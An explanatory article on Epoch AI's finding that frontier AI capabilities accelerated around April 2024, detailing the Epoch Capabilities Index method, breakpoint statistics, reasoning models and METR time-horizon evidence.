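# Epoch AI's finding that frontier AI progress sped up around 2024

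## What Epoch found and how its index works

In December 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in artificial intelligence, reported that the best AI models had improved almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. Epoch measured this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single score inferred from its results on many tests. According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the highest score of any released model rose by about 8 points a year from December 2021 to April 2024, and by about 15 points a year from then until December 2025.

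GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 20 points higher on the index than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024. The frontier would take two and a half years to gain 20 points at the earlier pace and sixteen months at the later pace.

Epoch noted that the speed-up roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. A reasoning model is a language model trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write out long intermediate steps before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks and the training process adjusts it towards behaviour that earns reward. Epoch counts OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini as the first reasoning models. Both came out in September 2024, five months after the estimated date of the speed-up.

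### Why one test is not enough

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, that researchers use to score AI models. Once the leading models score near the maximum, the benchmark can no longer show which is better, and researchers call it saturated. According to Epoch AI, this usually takes one to three years.

Epoch's mathematics results show how this happens. GSM8K, a set of school word problems, separated the open models of 2023 well, with scores ranging from 17% for the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 to 70% for the largest. But OpenAI's GPT-4 had already scored 92% in March of that year, leaving later models only eight percentage points to gain. The OTIS Mock AIME, a harder test that imitates an American competition for strong school pupils, is nearly used up too, since scores rose from 1% for GPT-4 to 91% for GPT-5. On FrontierMath, a much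 harder set of problems, GPT-5 scored 27%, but GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, scored about zero. A test can't distinguish between models that all score zero, just as it can't distinguish between models that all get full marks.

A single trend line over four years therefore has to combine several benchmarks. Averaging the scores doesn't work, because different models have results on different benchmarks. An old model with results only on easy benchmarks would have a higher average than a new one with results only on hard benchmarks.

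### Putting models and tests on one scale

Examiners have long had the same problem when students sit different exams. They address it with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the test-takers' ability and the tests' difficulty together. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed a closely related method for AI models. Google DeepMind funded the paper, and two of its five authors work there. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index that grew out of the paper is an independent product, and Epoch holds full rights to it.

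Suppose a model called Old has taken only an easy test, a model called New has taken only a hard one, and both scored 50%. Their scores can't be compared directly because no model has taken both tests. A third model, Middle, then takes both and scores 80% on the easy test and 20% on the hard one. Middle did better than Old on the easy test, and New did better than Middle on the hard test, so New is the most capable of the three. Middle's two scores also show how much the tests differ in difficulty, which makes it possible to estimate the gap in capability between Old and New.

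To turn this into numbers, Epoch assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

expected score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, which is its index score, and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The expected score is 50% when C equals D, and it rises with C. The benchmark's slope, α, sets how sharply it rises around that point. The slope is steep when the tasks are all about equally hard, since a model that can do one needs little more capability to do most of them, and shallow when they range from trivial to very hard.

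In the invented case, a score of 50% puts Old at the easy test's difficulty and New at the hard test's. If both tests have a slope of 0.1, a score of 80% puts a model 13.9 points above a test's difficulty, and a score of 20% puts it 13.9 points below. So the hard test is about 28 points above the easy one, and New is about 28 points above Old.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. The two benchmarks have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but very different slopes.

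| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at index 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at index 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at index 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A model at 150 is 4.6 points above both difficulties. For WeirdML, multiplying by 0.08 gives 0.37, and σ(0.37) is 59%. For ARC-AGI, multiplying by 0.21 gives 0.97, and σ(0.97) is 72%. The same five points of progress can look like a modest gain on one benchmark and a large one on another, so no single chart is a good measure of the pace of AI progress. ARC-AGI separates models very well near its own difficulty but hardly at all elsewhere, while WeirdML separates them less finely over a much wider range.

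In the real calculation, Epoch does not know the slopes beforehand, so it estimates them together with every capability and difficulty from the whole table of results. The fit does not use release dates or computing power, so if the scores rise faster after some date, as in the December finding, that change is not an assumption of the method.

The index assumes that one number can represent a model's ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is untrue but defend it as the simplest assumption to try. Their curves predict scores fairly well, with an average R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 results. Some of the prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability implied on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images.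 Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) drops the assumption and gives each model four scores, including one for scientific knowledge and reasoning and another for agentic work.

### Which results go in, and why 130 and 150

An early version of the index drew on 1,123 results from 147 models and 39 benchmarks, and the index has since grown to 41 benchmarks. Epoch runs some of the tests itself, under consistent conditions, and takes other results from the benchmarks' creators, public leaderboards and the reports that developers publish with their models. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, Epoch looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, and it keeps older, easier ones so that the index can also measure weaker models. Each benchmark must yield a score between 0 and 1,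 which excludes rankings from head-to-head votes, such as WebDev Arena.

A model qualifies if at least four of its scores, after normalisation, fall between 0.1 and 0.9. Scores outside that range are weak evidence of a model's ability, since a score of 99% fits a model slightly above the test's difficulty level about as well as one far above it. Once a model qualifies, all of its scores count, including the extreme ones.

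Epoch normally leaves out models from before 2023, for which results are sparse. It included them in the December 2025 analysis, some with as few as three scores, though every early model at the frontier had at least four. Including them hardly changed the rankings. The early scores are still uncertain, and Epoch urged caution with them in the newsletter version, *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. Megatron-Turing NLG 530B, a Microsoft and NVIDIA model that was at the frontier in January 2022, has an estimated score of 110, with an uncertainty range from 94 to 127. That range is wider than the gap between the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

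Index values such as 110 or 150 depend on a convention. The formula would predict exactly the same test results if every capability and difficulty were doubled and every slope halved, or if 50 were added to every capability and difficulty. The data determine only relative positions, so the scale needs a chosen zero and unit, much as Celsius used the freezing and boiling points of water. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense language understanding, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Epoch wanted numbers in a more convenient range, so it fixed the same two models at 130 and 150 instead. One unit on the paper's scale therefore equals about 24 index points.

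### The change of method in November 2026

Ho and colleagues fitted their model by least squares. Their program searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. The search takes seconds and returns one best value for each unknown. It does not directly show how far off each value could be, so the researchers had to add a separate procedure to estimate that.

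Epoch has since replaced this with a Bayesian model, which starts with a broad range of possible values for every unknown and narrows it according to how well each value explains the scores. The index score is now the average of the remaining range, and Epoch publishes a 90% interval with it. Epoch made the switch in early November 2026. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote that Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry had "just updated" the calculation. Barry had already circulated a Bayesian version by that summer, when *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* built on it.

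Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says Epoch made the change to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly. Epoch can now estimate a 72% probability that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Bogaart and colleagues report that scores for models stronger than GPT-4 shifted by only about one point on average.

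The December 2025 result uses the old fit. Scores at the top of the scale shifted by an average of one point, which looks too small to erase a change from 8 points a year to 15. But that average excludes the weaker models of 2021 and 2022, and the slow early part of the trend depends on them.

The new model also treats errors differently. Least squares counts a miss of five percentage points the same wherever it occurs. The Bayesian version gives each benchmark its own level of noise, which is largest around an expected score of 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%, so the same miss counts for much more near the top of a test. It uses a beta distribution, which cannot produce a score of exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI clips perfect scores to 0.999 and zeros to 0.001 before fitting. The value 0.999 is arbitrary, and 0.99 or 0.9999 would have been just as reasonable. Within a week of the newsletter,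 Tim H (2026) reported in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice affects the results. Perfect scores are most common among strong models on old tests, so this effect is worth watching as more benchmarks saturate.

### What a point means, and what can distort it

According to Epoch AI, index values are meaningful only when models are compared with each other. The scale has no human baseline at 100 and no ceiling, so the record of 174 that Claude Fable 5.2 set in November 2026 means little without knowing that the previous record was 169. Epoch refits the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in the December 2025 data and 153.1 in the September 2026 data.

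Epoch describes the index's scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Critics dispute this, and the claim that the pace of progress nearly doubled depends on it, because the claim compares points gained low on the scale with points gained higher up. Epoch adds that other quantities need not rise linearly with the index. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by the evaluator METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% success. At that ratio, a steady rise in the index corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon.

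GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Epoch's index. That gap corresponds to a rise from 7% to 91% on the mock AIME and from 1% to 27% on FrontierMath.

Flaws in the underlying benchmark scores carry over into Epoch's index and the findings based on it. Developers choose which results to publish and may leave out unflattering ones. Epoch therefore runs its own evaluations and collects results from independent leaderboards, both of which report scores whether or not they are flattering. This reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because the index still uses some developer-reported scores, especially for older benchmarks.

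Training aimed at particular benchmarks is harder to deal with. A developer can tune a model to do well on a popular test without improving it as much at anything else, and an independent rerun of that test will reproduce the inflated score. Epoch acknowledges that the index then overstates the model's capability. It also cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the true gap between open and proprietary models is larger than the index shows. Using a broad mix of benchmarks reduces the effect of tuning for any one of them, but helps less if developers tune for many of the popular ones at once.

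Such errors can also affect the estimates for other models. In the invented case, suppose Middle had trained on questions like those in the easy test and scored 90% on it instead of 80%. The estimated distance between Old and New would grow from 28 points to 36, even though neither model had changed. In the real index, many models link each pair of benchmarks, so one inflated score does much less harm.

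These distortions would affect the measured speed-up only if they changed over time. If developers had inflated their models' scores by the same few points every year, all the scores would be too high, but the rate of progress would be unaffected. An increase in the use or effectiveness of benchmark-targeted training around 2024 would make the later part of the line steeper, even if the models' wider abilities had kept improving at their old pace.

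## How the April 2024 break was estimated

The December 2025 analysis covers 149 models released over four years. Epoch AI had only two usable models from 2019 and 2020, so it started the sample in December 2021 to avoid a long gap.

For the trend line, Epoch went through the 149 models in order of release and kept each one that scored higher than every model before it. This left 17 models, from DeepMind's Gopher in December 2021 to Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which anchors the scale at 130, is not among them because Gemini 1.5 Pro had reached 132 a month earlier.

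Epoch then fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint:

frontier score at date t = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − T)

T is the breakpoint, b is the rate of progress before it, and b + c is the rate after it. The second line starts where the first one ends, so the rate can change at the breakpoint but the score can't jump. Epoch tried 5,000 values of T, leaving out the earliest and latest tenth of the dates. For each value, it fitted a, b and c by least squares. It then chose the date with the smallest total squared error across all 17 models.

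The estimated break is at 8 April 2024. The fitted rate is 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, which is 1.85 times as fast. The two lines together have an R² of 0.965.

In its first version, Epoch moved the second line up or down until it met the first. After feedback that this made the second line fit worse than it could, Epoch fitted both lines together. This changed the rates by only about 0.1 points a year and moved the break from 9 April to 8 April.

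### Are two lines better than one?

A single straight line already fits these scores well. Calculated afresh from Epoch's table, it has a slope of 10.9 points a year and an R² of 0.94. Two joined lines can never fit worse than one, since setting c to zero turns them back into a single line. The improvement therefore has to be large enough to justify the extra parameters. Epoch judged this with two standard measures, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria:

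AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

Here n is the number of points, RSS is the squared error and k is the number of fitted parameters. Lower AIC and BIC values are better. A single line has two parameters, and the joined lines have four, including the breakpoint. Adding the second line cuts the squared error from about 237 to 138. According to Epoch AI, AIC falls from 48.8 to 43.6 and BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. Epoch converts the AIC difference into an evidence ratio of 13.5 in favour of two lines, and the BIC difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7.

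The evidence ratio of 13.5 overstates the support for two lines. Plain AIC is a large-sample approximation, and with few points it tends to favour the more complicated curve. The usual correction, which Epoch's figures do not include, adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1). With 17 points, it adds 0.9 to the single line's AIC and 3.3 to that of the joined lines, for totals of 49.7 and 46.9. This lowers the evidence ratio to about 4. Many statisticians also count the size of the random scatter as a parameter, which lowers the ratio further to 2.2. Both ratios still favour two lines, but only slightly.

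Epoch also checked how much the result depends on particular models. It drew 2,000 random samples of 17 points from the original 17 frontier points, with repeats allowed. Two lines had the lower AIC in 90% of the samples and the lower BIC in about 80%. These percentages probably overstate the case for two lines, because a sample contains only about 11 different models on average but both formulas count 17 points, which makes the penalty for extra parameters too light.

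Epoch used a similar procedure to get its 90% intervals, this time resampling the dataset and recalculating the frontier for each sample. The intervals were 6 to 11 points a year for the rate before the break, 13 to 18 points a year for the rate after it, and 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up. As Epoch describes it, the procedure varies which models are in the data but not their scores, so the intervals don't account for any error in the scores.

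The interval for the breakpoint runs from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024, so the exact date of 8 April 2024 deserves little weight. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024, just outside that interval. If the break is placed on that day, the squared error for Epoch's 17 scores is 159, much closer to the 138 of the best fit than to the 237 of a single line. The estimated speed-up is again about 1.85 times.

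Progress may have sped up gradually, without a sudden break. Epoch AI acknowledged that it had not compared its two lines with smooth exponential growth, and left this for later work. When it introduced the underlying method to general readers, it also noted that real accelerations might be more continuous than a single breakpoint allows. A parabola fitted to the 17 scores, with a rate that climbs steadily from 6 to 16 points a year, has a corrected AIC of 47.9, only one point worse than the two lines, which is too small a difference to decide between them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) later compared eight kinds of curve, including an exponential.

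### The uneven years before the break

Only six of the 17 frontier models came out before the break, and four of those came out within 14 weeks of each other.

| Model | Release date | Index score | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 8 December 2021 | 104.0 | 82 to 110 |
| GLaM | 13 December 2021 | 109.0 | 89 to 116 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG 530B | 28 January 2022 | 110.0 | 94 to 127 |
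| GPT-3.5 | 15 March 2022 | 118.6 | 104 to 122 |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 125.8 | 115 to 133 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 126.6 | 118 to 131 |

The frontier gained about 22 points in the 15 months from Gopher to GPT-4, or roughly 17 points a year, which is slightly faster than the fitted rate after April 2024. It gained less than one point over the next year, until Claude 3 Opus. The rate of 8.3 points a year is an average of these two stretches, and the fitted line describes neither well. The line passes six points above Gopher, six below GPT-3.5 and five below GPT-4. Those three models account for about three quarters of the squared error that remains after fitting both lines.

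The same scores also fit a different history, in which progress was fast, nearly stopped for a year, and then became fast again. In that case, the April 2024 break marks the end of a pause, after which progress returned to its earlier pace. Epoch could not have detected this pattern because its model allowed only one break.

The pause is the long period when GPT-4 led the index. In a later analysis, Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led for 352 days, while no other model up to June 2026 led for more than 98 days. The median lead among the 17 models that followed it was about seven weeks. Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is well within the uncertainty. Claude 3 Opus took the lead by 0.8 points, and its uncertainty range lies entirely inside GPT-4's.

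The pause may partly reflect errors in the scores. A running maximum keeps any overestimate at the top until a later model passes it, so if GPT-4's score is a few points too high, the frontier rises too steeply before March 2023 and looks too flat afterwards. Epoch's table gives some reason to suspect this, since the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 121.9, four points below the March version. That difference could be a real decline or noise in the estimates.

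The steep rise before GPT-4 is doubtful too. The frontier gained five points in the five days between Gopher and GLaM, which is too short a time for AI to have improved that much. The frontier is a running maximum, so it starts with whichever model comes first in the data, and a weak first model makes the early climb look steeper. Ho and colleagues left models from before 2023 out of their main analysis because the early results are also too sparse to be reliable.

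### What happens without the early models

Epoch AI reports that its conclusions "do not change substantially" when it leaves out the models from before 2023. The following table tests this using Epoch's published scores, keeping the break at 8 April 2024 and changing only the earliest model included. The first row is Epoch's own result, and the others are new calculations.

| First model in the record | Points a year before the break | Points a year after the break | Speed-up |
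|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (December 2021) | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.85 times |
| GPT-3.5 (March 2022) | 4.5 | 16.0 | 3.6 times |
| LLaMA-65B (February 2023) | 10.6 | 16.0 | 1.5 times |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.7 | 16.2 | 6 times |

Epoch is right about the direction of the change, since the later rate is higher than the earlier one in every row. The later rate also varies little between rows, because it is estimated from 11 models with better data. The earlier rate is far less stable. Starting the record 18 days later, with GPT-4 instead of LLaMA-65B, reduces it from 10.6 points a year to 2.7.

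In its September 2026 update, Epoch AI started the trend at GPT-4, which it judged to be the first frontier model in the standard data. If it had only deleted everything before 2023, the trend would have started at LLaMA-65B, an open model from Meta. That model was never at the frontier, since GPT-3.5 had scored almost ten points more a year earlier. Starting at GPT-4 avoids the unreliable early scores, but it leaves the December analysis with only two frontier models before the break, both from the flat stretch. Two models are too few to establish the normal pace before the break. The "almost twice as fast" estimate therefore depends heavily on where the record begins, while the rate of about 16 points a year since spring 2024 does not.

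### An earlier test and its false alarms

Ho and colleagues had already found a similar break. In their paper, they also tested whether this kind of index could give early warning of a sudden acceleration, for example if AI systems began to automate AI research. They did this by building artificial histories in which they knew the right answer.

In a typical simulated history, 600 models appeared over ten years. Their capabilities rose at a steady rate until a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, and then two, four or eight times as fast. The difficulty of 30 benchmarks rose steadily throughout. Each model received scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the researchers discarded scores near zero or 100%. They then estimated the capabilities from the scores alone and fitted two joined lines to the frontier. If the later rate exceeded the earlier one by more than a set factor,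 they counted this as a detected acceleration.

With moderate noise and all models speeding up together, the test detected a doubling within two to three months. Noise affected detection time most, and raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long on average. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did.

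The test also raised many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues ran it on histories with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Epoch AI's summary for general readers mentions that the test detected acceleration within two to three months, but it doesn't mention the false alarms.

The test placed a break in April 2024 when run on real data from 2023 onwards. The frontier rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after it, or about 8.4 and 16.4 points a year on the current index's scale. The ratio of 1.95 is just below the paper's threshold of 2 for detecting an acceleration, so the test did not detect one. Adding the older models lowered the ratio to about 1.7 and moved the break to mid-2024.

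This agrees closely with the December result but doesn't independently confirm it, because both analyses use largely the same benchmark scores and fit the same kind of joined lines. The false-alarm rate doesn't carry over directly to the December analysis, which compared the fits by AIC and BIC, whereas Ho and colleagues used a fixed threshold for the ratio. But both methods search many possible dates for the best fit, which gives random bumps in the data more chances to look like a break. AIC and BIC count the breakpoint as one ordinary parameter, which is probably too small a penalty for such a search.

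The artificial histories also contained many more models, about 60 a year, whereas the real frontier gained only two in 2022 and one in 2023. Ho and colleagues called their detection method "fairly *ad hoc*" and recommended using it to flag possible accelerations and then checking them against other evidence.

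## Reasoning models and the evidence from other measures

The December 2025 analysis used one measure and tested only whether two joined lines fit it better than one line. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, which Epoch AI published in April 2026, used four measures and compared eight kinds of curve. Its test was also harder, because a curve had to predict scores from later months.

### Four measures and eight curves

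The first measure was the index, and the second was METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Epoch took the logarithm of the time horizon, so a horizon that doubles at regular intervals appears as a straight line. Epoch built the other two measures from results on individual questions, using the same kind of S-shaped curve as in the index. One combines the mathematics benchmarks MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME with results from MathArena, which tests models on competition problems. The other covers WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

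In the formulas below, y is the score and t is the time in years since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | Growth it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | The same rate throughout |
| Reasoning split | a + bt, fitted separately to reasoning and other models | A jump and a change of rate |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two that meet at a breakpoint | A change of rate without a jump |
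| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | A rate that rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | A rate that rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | A rate that grows by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | A score that becomes infinite at date t₀ |

For the index, Epoch fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far its predictions missed over the next six months. It repeated this process, adding one model at a time and refitting the curves, until it ran out of data. A curve that bends to follow noise does badly on this test, because the noise doesn't continue. Epoch chose the six-month window in advance to balance looking far ahead with having enough data to check the predictions.

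Progress had sped up on the index, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across the three measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level, and their scores rose two to three times as fast. Epoch got similar results when it kept only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and when it converted the record into daily values so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

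The study could not determine the exact shape of growth, because several other accelerating curves predicted each measure about as well as the split did. Epoch tested the top-ranked curve for each measure by leaving out observations and checking whether another curve then predicted better. It counted any curve that did so in at least 5% of these trials among the best performers.

A few years of data can't settle whether progress sped up suddenly or gradually. For example, one curve might rise by 6 points a year for eighteen months and then by 14 points a year for the next eighteen, while another speeds up steadily from 6 to 14 points a year over the same three years. Both gain 30 points, and they are never more than 3 points apart, which is within the uncertainty of many index scores. If both patterns continue for another three years, the curves end up 12 points apart.

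### The measure that did not speed up

On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch offers two possible explanations. One is that WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and developers have not targeted these conditions in their recent reinforcement learning. The other is that the data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which may be too little to show a break. Epoch's prediction test for this measure also began in January 2025, after the first reasoning models were out.

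The benchmark's creator got a similar result with a different method. *WeirdML time horizons* converts the scores into METR's kind of measure, using language models to guess how long each of 17 tasks would take a human researcher. The horizon doubled about every 4.8 months, from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with no change in pace in spring 2024. The creator gives this little weight because only a couple of the ten models came out before then. The guessed times are also uncertain. On three tasks, the creator's own estimates were three to eight times lower.

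Even so, a doubling time of 4.8 months is not slow, since it lies between METR's older figure of about seven months and its newer one of about four. Performance on WeirdML may have improved quickly from the start, which would have left less room for reasoning models to raise the pace.

### Two lines that do not meet

In September 2026, Epoch AI applied the split between reasoning and non-reasoning models to newer index data. The frontier of reasoning models had risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The estimate for non-reasoning models uses ten record-setting models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and the estimate for reasoning models uses thirteen, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5.

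When OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the other at about 132.6. The gap of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the slower rate, but it is uncertain. Epoch's 90% range for a new model on that date runs from 133 to 141 on the reasoning line and from 127 to 138 on the other.

This gap may explain why the December analysis put the break in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. That analysis used two joined lines, which could approximate a jump in September only if the steep section started earlier. If both September trend lines are extended backwards, they cross in early February 2024. But a break then would put the steep line 4 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. Models like that one move the best-fitting break later, towards September, so April is a plausible result. An April break is therefore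 compatible with a change that began in September, but doesn't prove it.

### Did reasoning cause the speed-up?

"Reasoning" covers three changes that arrived within a few months of each other. Developers did more reinforcement learning after the initial training and let models use more computation on each answer, and the models began to write out their intermediate steps. The models that set the later records generally combine all three, so Epoch's data can't show how much each contributed.

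There is better evidence that the whole package raised scores. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, built its reasoning model R1 on the same base model as the earlier DeepSeek-V3. In Epoch's table, V3 scores 133.1 and R1, released 25 days later, scores 139.7. Alibaba released two versions of its large Qwen3 model in July 2025, and the "Thinking" version scores 5.7 points more than the "Instruct" version. The "Thinking" version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scores only 1 point more than the original, but the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap heavily.

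Such pairs are evidence of a jump, but much weaker evidence of the faster rate that followed, because a new technique can raise scores once without speeding up later progress. The two lines in the September analysis also cover mostly different periods. The non-reasoning line ends in February 2025, and only two of the thirteen record-setting reasoning models came out before then. If all AI development had sped up in late 2024 for a reason unrelated to reasoning models, the reasoning line would still be steeper.

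Epoch's scores give some support to that possibility. The top score among non-reasoning models rose only 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. It rose 10 points in the next 11 months, up to GPT-4.5, or about 11 points a year, which is not far below the reasoning models' 14. If GPT-4's score is an overestimate, correcting it would raise the early gain but not change the later one.

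When o1-preview appeared, the best non-reasoning model was still Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, so 7.6 of those 10 points came in the following five and a half months. Some of the new training methods may have spread to models that Epoch counts as non-reasoning, for instance if developers trained them on answers written by reasoning models. Ordinary scaling may also explain the gain, since OpenAI described GPT-4.5 as its largest model when it came out. The index can't distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that the speed-up was not confined to models labeled as reasoning models.

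If reinforcement learning was the main cause, the faster pace may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that progress will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing spending. A developer can increase its spending on reinforcement learning many times over in a year while it is a small part of the budget, but once it is a large part, it can't grow much faster than the whole budget.

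### METR's time horizon

METR's measure is a useful check on the index because METR designs its own tasks and times people on them. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the suite METR used until May 2026 has 228 tasks. Several software engineers typically attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timing and used an expert's estimate.

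METR then fits a curve for each model:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human t minutes, α reflects the model's ability, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. If α = 6 and β = 1, the horizon is 64 minutes, and the model would succeed on 75% of half-hour tasks and 29% of two-hour ones. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading it as the time an AI system can work alone.

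METR researchers including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) originally found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. Epoch's December 2025 analysis estimated a 40% speed-up starting in October 2024, which would cut a seven-month doubling time to five months. Other estimates are higher. As of August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically, making the 2025 pace about 1.5 times the historical one. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the horizon grows tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, which is slightly more than twice the rate on a logarithmic scale.

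METR's time horizons are less certain than their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) included the uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, the human times for the long tasks would be too short, which could change the doubling time.

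An error that affects only recent models matters more for the speed-up. METR found one in its own calculation in early 2026, and correcting it lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or roughly six weeks of progress at the recent pace, which is too small to remove the speed-up.

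A more awkward problem comes from Nguyen and Fithian, who estimated how hard each task is for AI and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Raising the horizon tenfold from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it tenfold from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had one of about 50 minutes, so the frontier crossed the easier range during the period when growth seems to have sped up.

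This could account for part of the measured change, but a stretch of easy gains should produce only a temporary burst. The horizon kept growing quickly past 30 minutes, from about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 that November. Later points are much noisier. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model. METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks.

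### Is the growth still speeding up?

A horizon that doubles at a constant interval grows exponentially. Some forecasters expect the doubling time to keep shrinking, which would make growth faster than exponential. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's results aren't enough to tell which is happening.

The analysis fitted ability, task difficulty and the trend over time together, and allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. Four trends fit almost equally well: a straight line on the logarithmic scale, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. Their forecasts differ widely. The straight line has a doubling time of 4.3 months and reaches a horizon of 125 years in July 2032 on average, while the quadratic reaches it in December 2029.

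In the replies, a METR researcher objected that the main analysis left out data going back to 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would best fit the whole period. The author added the older models and again found little difference between the curves, but the older results produced a visible kink that no single smooth curve fit well. The author places the kink near the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, roughly where the post's main dataset begins.

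The reanalysis does little to weaken the case for a speed-up in 2024, because its four curves mostly describe what happened after the kink, and the author did not try fitting two lines with a break. The author mainly disputes the further claim that growth has kept accelerating since.

The author also argued that METR's 80% horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time, were about ten times too long. METR's side had the stronger case. The author withdrew the description of METR's method that the criticism relied on, and a statistician who works with METR had built a similar model whose 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's. Whichever side is right, the dispute is about the length of the horizons and hardly affects their growth.

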